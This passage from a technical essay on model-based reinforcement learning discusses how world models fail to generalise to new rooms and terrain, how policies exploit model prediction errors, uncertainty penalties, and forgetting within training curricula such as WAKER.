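Correcting the scale afterwards has had mixed results. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length. On the published model, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%, but the share within two standard deviations was only 84% instead of 95%. For retrained models on walks they had never seen, the multipliers worked in only 72 of 180 checks. A more dependable safeguard for a curriculum would be to set aside some real episodes from each kind of terrain and compare the model's errors on them with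 the estimates. Noise would inflate some of these errors, but the comparison could still reveal terrain where disagreement is low and error is high.

### Familiar rules in an unfamiliar room

A model can also fail because of the form of its observations. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) studied this in FourRooms, a grid world where an agent turns left or right or moves forward one cell unless something blocks it. They trained two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in a single room for 100,000 steps, froze them, and measured their one-step prediction errors in three other rooms. The rooms have different walls and obstacles but the same rules of movement, so a model that had learned the rules should have needed little or no further training.

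The results depended strongly on what the agent observed. When agents received their coordinates on the whole map and the direction they faced, their prediction errors rose in the unseen rooms, especially where both coordinates lay outside the training range. When agents instead received their direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side, their predictions stayed much more accurate. Agents that received both kinds of information fell in between.

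New rooms change both the location and the layout, so Mesbah and Wu also moved the training room sideways by 26 or 39 cells without changing anything inside it. Predictions from coordinates got worse the further the room moved. The training room covers only a twelfth of the coordinate scale in each direction, so the networks had never received coordinates like the new ones. Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that distances to the walls are an unusually favourable choice for this test, because moving the room does not change them.

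Learning a latent state did not solve the problem. Mesbah and Wu trained a simple classifier to read the agent's direction from TD-MPC's latent state in the training room. The classifier did not always work in the other rooms, because TD-MPC had encoded direction differently there.

A curriculum could train the model in all four rooms, which would probably reduce its errors there. But the model might learn the rule for moving forward separately for each range of coordinates and fail again in a fifth room. Error would then be high in every new room, and the curriculum would use episodes there to teach a rule the model should already have learned.

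Varying the layout can turn missing information into noise, because coordinates do not show the agent where the obstacles are. If an obstacle blocks a certain cell in half of the layouts, a model without memory can do no better than predict a 50% chance of moving, and its squared error stays at 0.25, as it does for the coin. No choice of layouts can fix this while they all look the same to the model. WAKER's regret bound does not cover such cases, because it assumes an encoder that loses nothing important.

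Context-aware world models receive or infer the missing information. Mesbah and Wu describe two, both based on Dreamer. Prasanna and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary Dreamer generalised weakly to new settings and gave it the setting as an extra input. Röder and colleagues (2026) added a module that infers the setting from experience. For the walker, the extra input would be the amplitude and length scale of the hills. The model could then use one description of the legs on every terrain and adjust only what depends on the ground.

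A context input works only if someone can measure the setting when the agent is in use, while a model that infers the context needs some experience first. With either approach, predictions may still be poor on hills steeper than any in training, because the network may handle an unfamiliar context value as badly as an unfamiliar coordinate. Still, a curriculum could easily provide context during training, since it sets θ itself and could pass the value to the model. Rigter and colleagues instead rely on the model's recurrent memory to infer the setting. Mesbah and Wu did not test a recurrent model, so their results do not show how well that works.

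### Policies that profit from model errors

Model errors do more damage once a policy trains inside the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy searches for actions with a high predicted return, so it can exploit places where the model is wrong. Suppose 100 gaits would all earn 50 in reality, and the model's predictions for them have independent random errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest prediction will be about 62.5, but that gait will still earn 50, because choosing the highest prediction favors gaits whose returns the model overestimates.

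In Berger and colleagues' experiments, imagined rewards were systematically too high, while predictions that started from up-to-date observations at every step were accurate. One cause may be that the policy seeks high returns. Berger and colleagues also suggest that imagined sequences drift towards familiar states, which tend to have high rewards if the agent has practised the task. A reward-free agent's familiar states may not earn much on a later task, so the same drift could make its predictions too high or too low.

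A world model can predict reward accurately and still be unsafe to optimise against. Vakalis tested five sizes of a published TD-MPC2 model on the cheetah running task. The largest was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the worst dynamics error, and its return collapsed. This is weak evidence for a general rule because the five models are related and were tested on only one task.

Vakalis also compared TD-MPC2 with LeWorldModel, which learns from video without any task signal. LeWorldModel had less than half of TD-MPC2's error in predicting quantities such as the cheetah's speed, which is encouraging for reward-free training, although the two models also differ in design and inputs. But when Vakalis changed the cheetah's actions slightly, LeWorldModel's predictions of the effect on speed five steps later were worse than predicting no effect at all. The predicted change in its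 latent state was roughly right overall, but wrong in the part that carried information about speed. A curriculum that scores environments by error across the entire latent state could easily miss such a mistake.

The usual remedies are shorter imagined sequences, more real data, and caution where the model is uncertain. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) proposes trusting the model only where one network's prediction is close to those of the others. A common alternative lowers the reward in uncertain places:

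penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

The weight λ can correct a spread that is too small only if the spread is too small by a constant factor. In the model Singh tested, that factor grew from 6.6 to 31 over a long forecast, so the policy's penalty for errors late in the sequence would be too small.

Disagreement can also measure the wrong risk. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that steers between eight fixed and four moving obstacles using distance readings. The robot crashed in 26% of 200 episodes without a penalty on disagreement and in 34% with a strong one. The increase of 16 crashes could partly be due to chance, but the penalty clearly did not make the robot safer. Wang explains that the penalty pushes the robot towards places where its next position is easy to predict, which may be right beside an obstacle.

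Penalizing danger directly worked far better. A penalty for getting close to obstacles reduced crashes to 1%, and one from a small network trained on past crashes reduced them to 14%. Both penalties require a definition of failure, so they belong in the task phase. Wang limits the conclusion to partially observable tasks with abrupt costs, and says that disagreement penalties give more sensible results in smooth, fully observed ones.

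If a policy exploits a mistake in the world model that no penalty catches, running the policy in the real environment produces data for correcting that mistake. A few-shot agent can therefore recover from errors that a zero-shot agent cannot discover. This is another reason to be careful with very long training in imagination, which slowed later learning in Keller and colleagues' Craftax experiments.

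### Losing old terrain as the curriculum moves on

Neural networks can forget what they learned earlier when they train mostly on something new, which could happen in a curriculum that moves from gentle to steep hills. Bhaskara and Wang note that many curiosity rewards make forgetting more likely, because they depend only on the agent's current observation and don't reward it for retaining older knowledge. Their own derivation starts from the change in error over everything the agent has seen. They did not measure forgetting separately, so their experiment does not show how much it matters.

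WAKER's main protection is its data buffer, which keeps every episode. If flat ground made up 20% of the first 1,000 episodes and 5% of the next 6,400, the buffer would still hold 520 flat episodes, or 7% of the total. A buffer that kept only the latest 2,000 episodes would hold about 100, so buffer size can matter as much as the curriculum.

The results suggest WAKER forgot little. WAKER-M's average scores on terrain were mostly close to those under domain randomisation, and having less data on easy ground could explain a gap this small without any forgetting. A direct test would be to save the world model at regular intervals and measure each saved copy's error on the same flat episodes. If the error fell and later rose, the model would have forgotten something.

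Mesbah and Wu group the other remedies by what they change. Some methods choose more carefully which old data to store and replay. Others keep two models, one general and one for the current task, or penalise changes to important weights. Many of these methods require a signal when the task changes, which a curriculum can provide because it makes the changes itself. Old data also stay valid under a curriculum, since a recording of flat ground remains correct however steep the current terrain is. If the world itself has changed, old recordings may make the model learn something false. Replay is therefore safer with a curriculum than in most continual learning, as long as there is room to store the data.

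### Which failures a curriculum can repair

Choosing environments well can fix errors caused by too little data on settings within the training range, including many errors that a policy would otherwise exploit. It can also prevent forgetting if every kind of setting keeps a reasonable share of the episodes. It cannot supply information that the model's inputs or encoder leave out, and it has little influence on how a model represents coordinates or hills outside the training range.

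A badly scored curriculum can do more harm than uniform sampling. If it follows raw prediction error, it can spend most episodes on noisy environments. If it follows disagreement, it can prolong mistakes that all the networks share, because terrain where they are wrong in the same way scores low and gets few episodes that could correct the model. WAKER's random draws limit this damage. If the estimates are normally distributed, terrain that scores two standard deviations below the mean still gets about 27% as many episodes under WAKER-M as under domain randomisation, compared with about 8% without the random draws.
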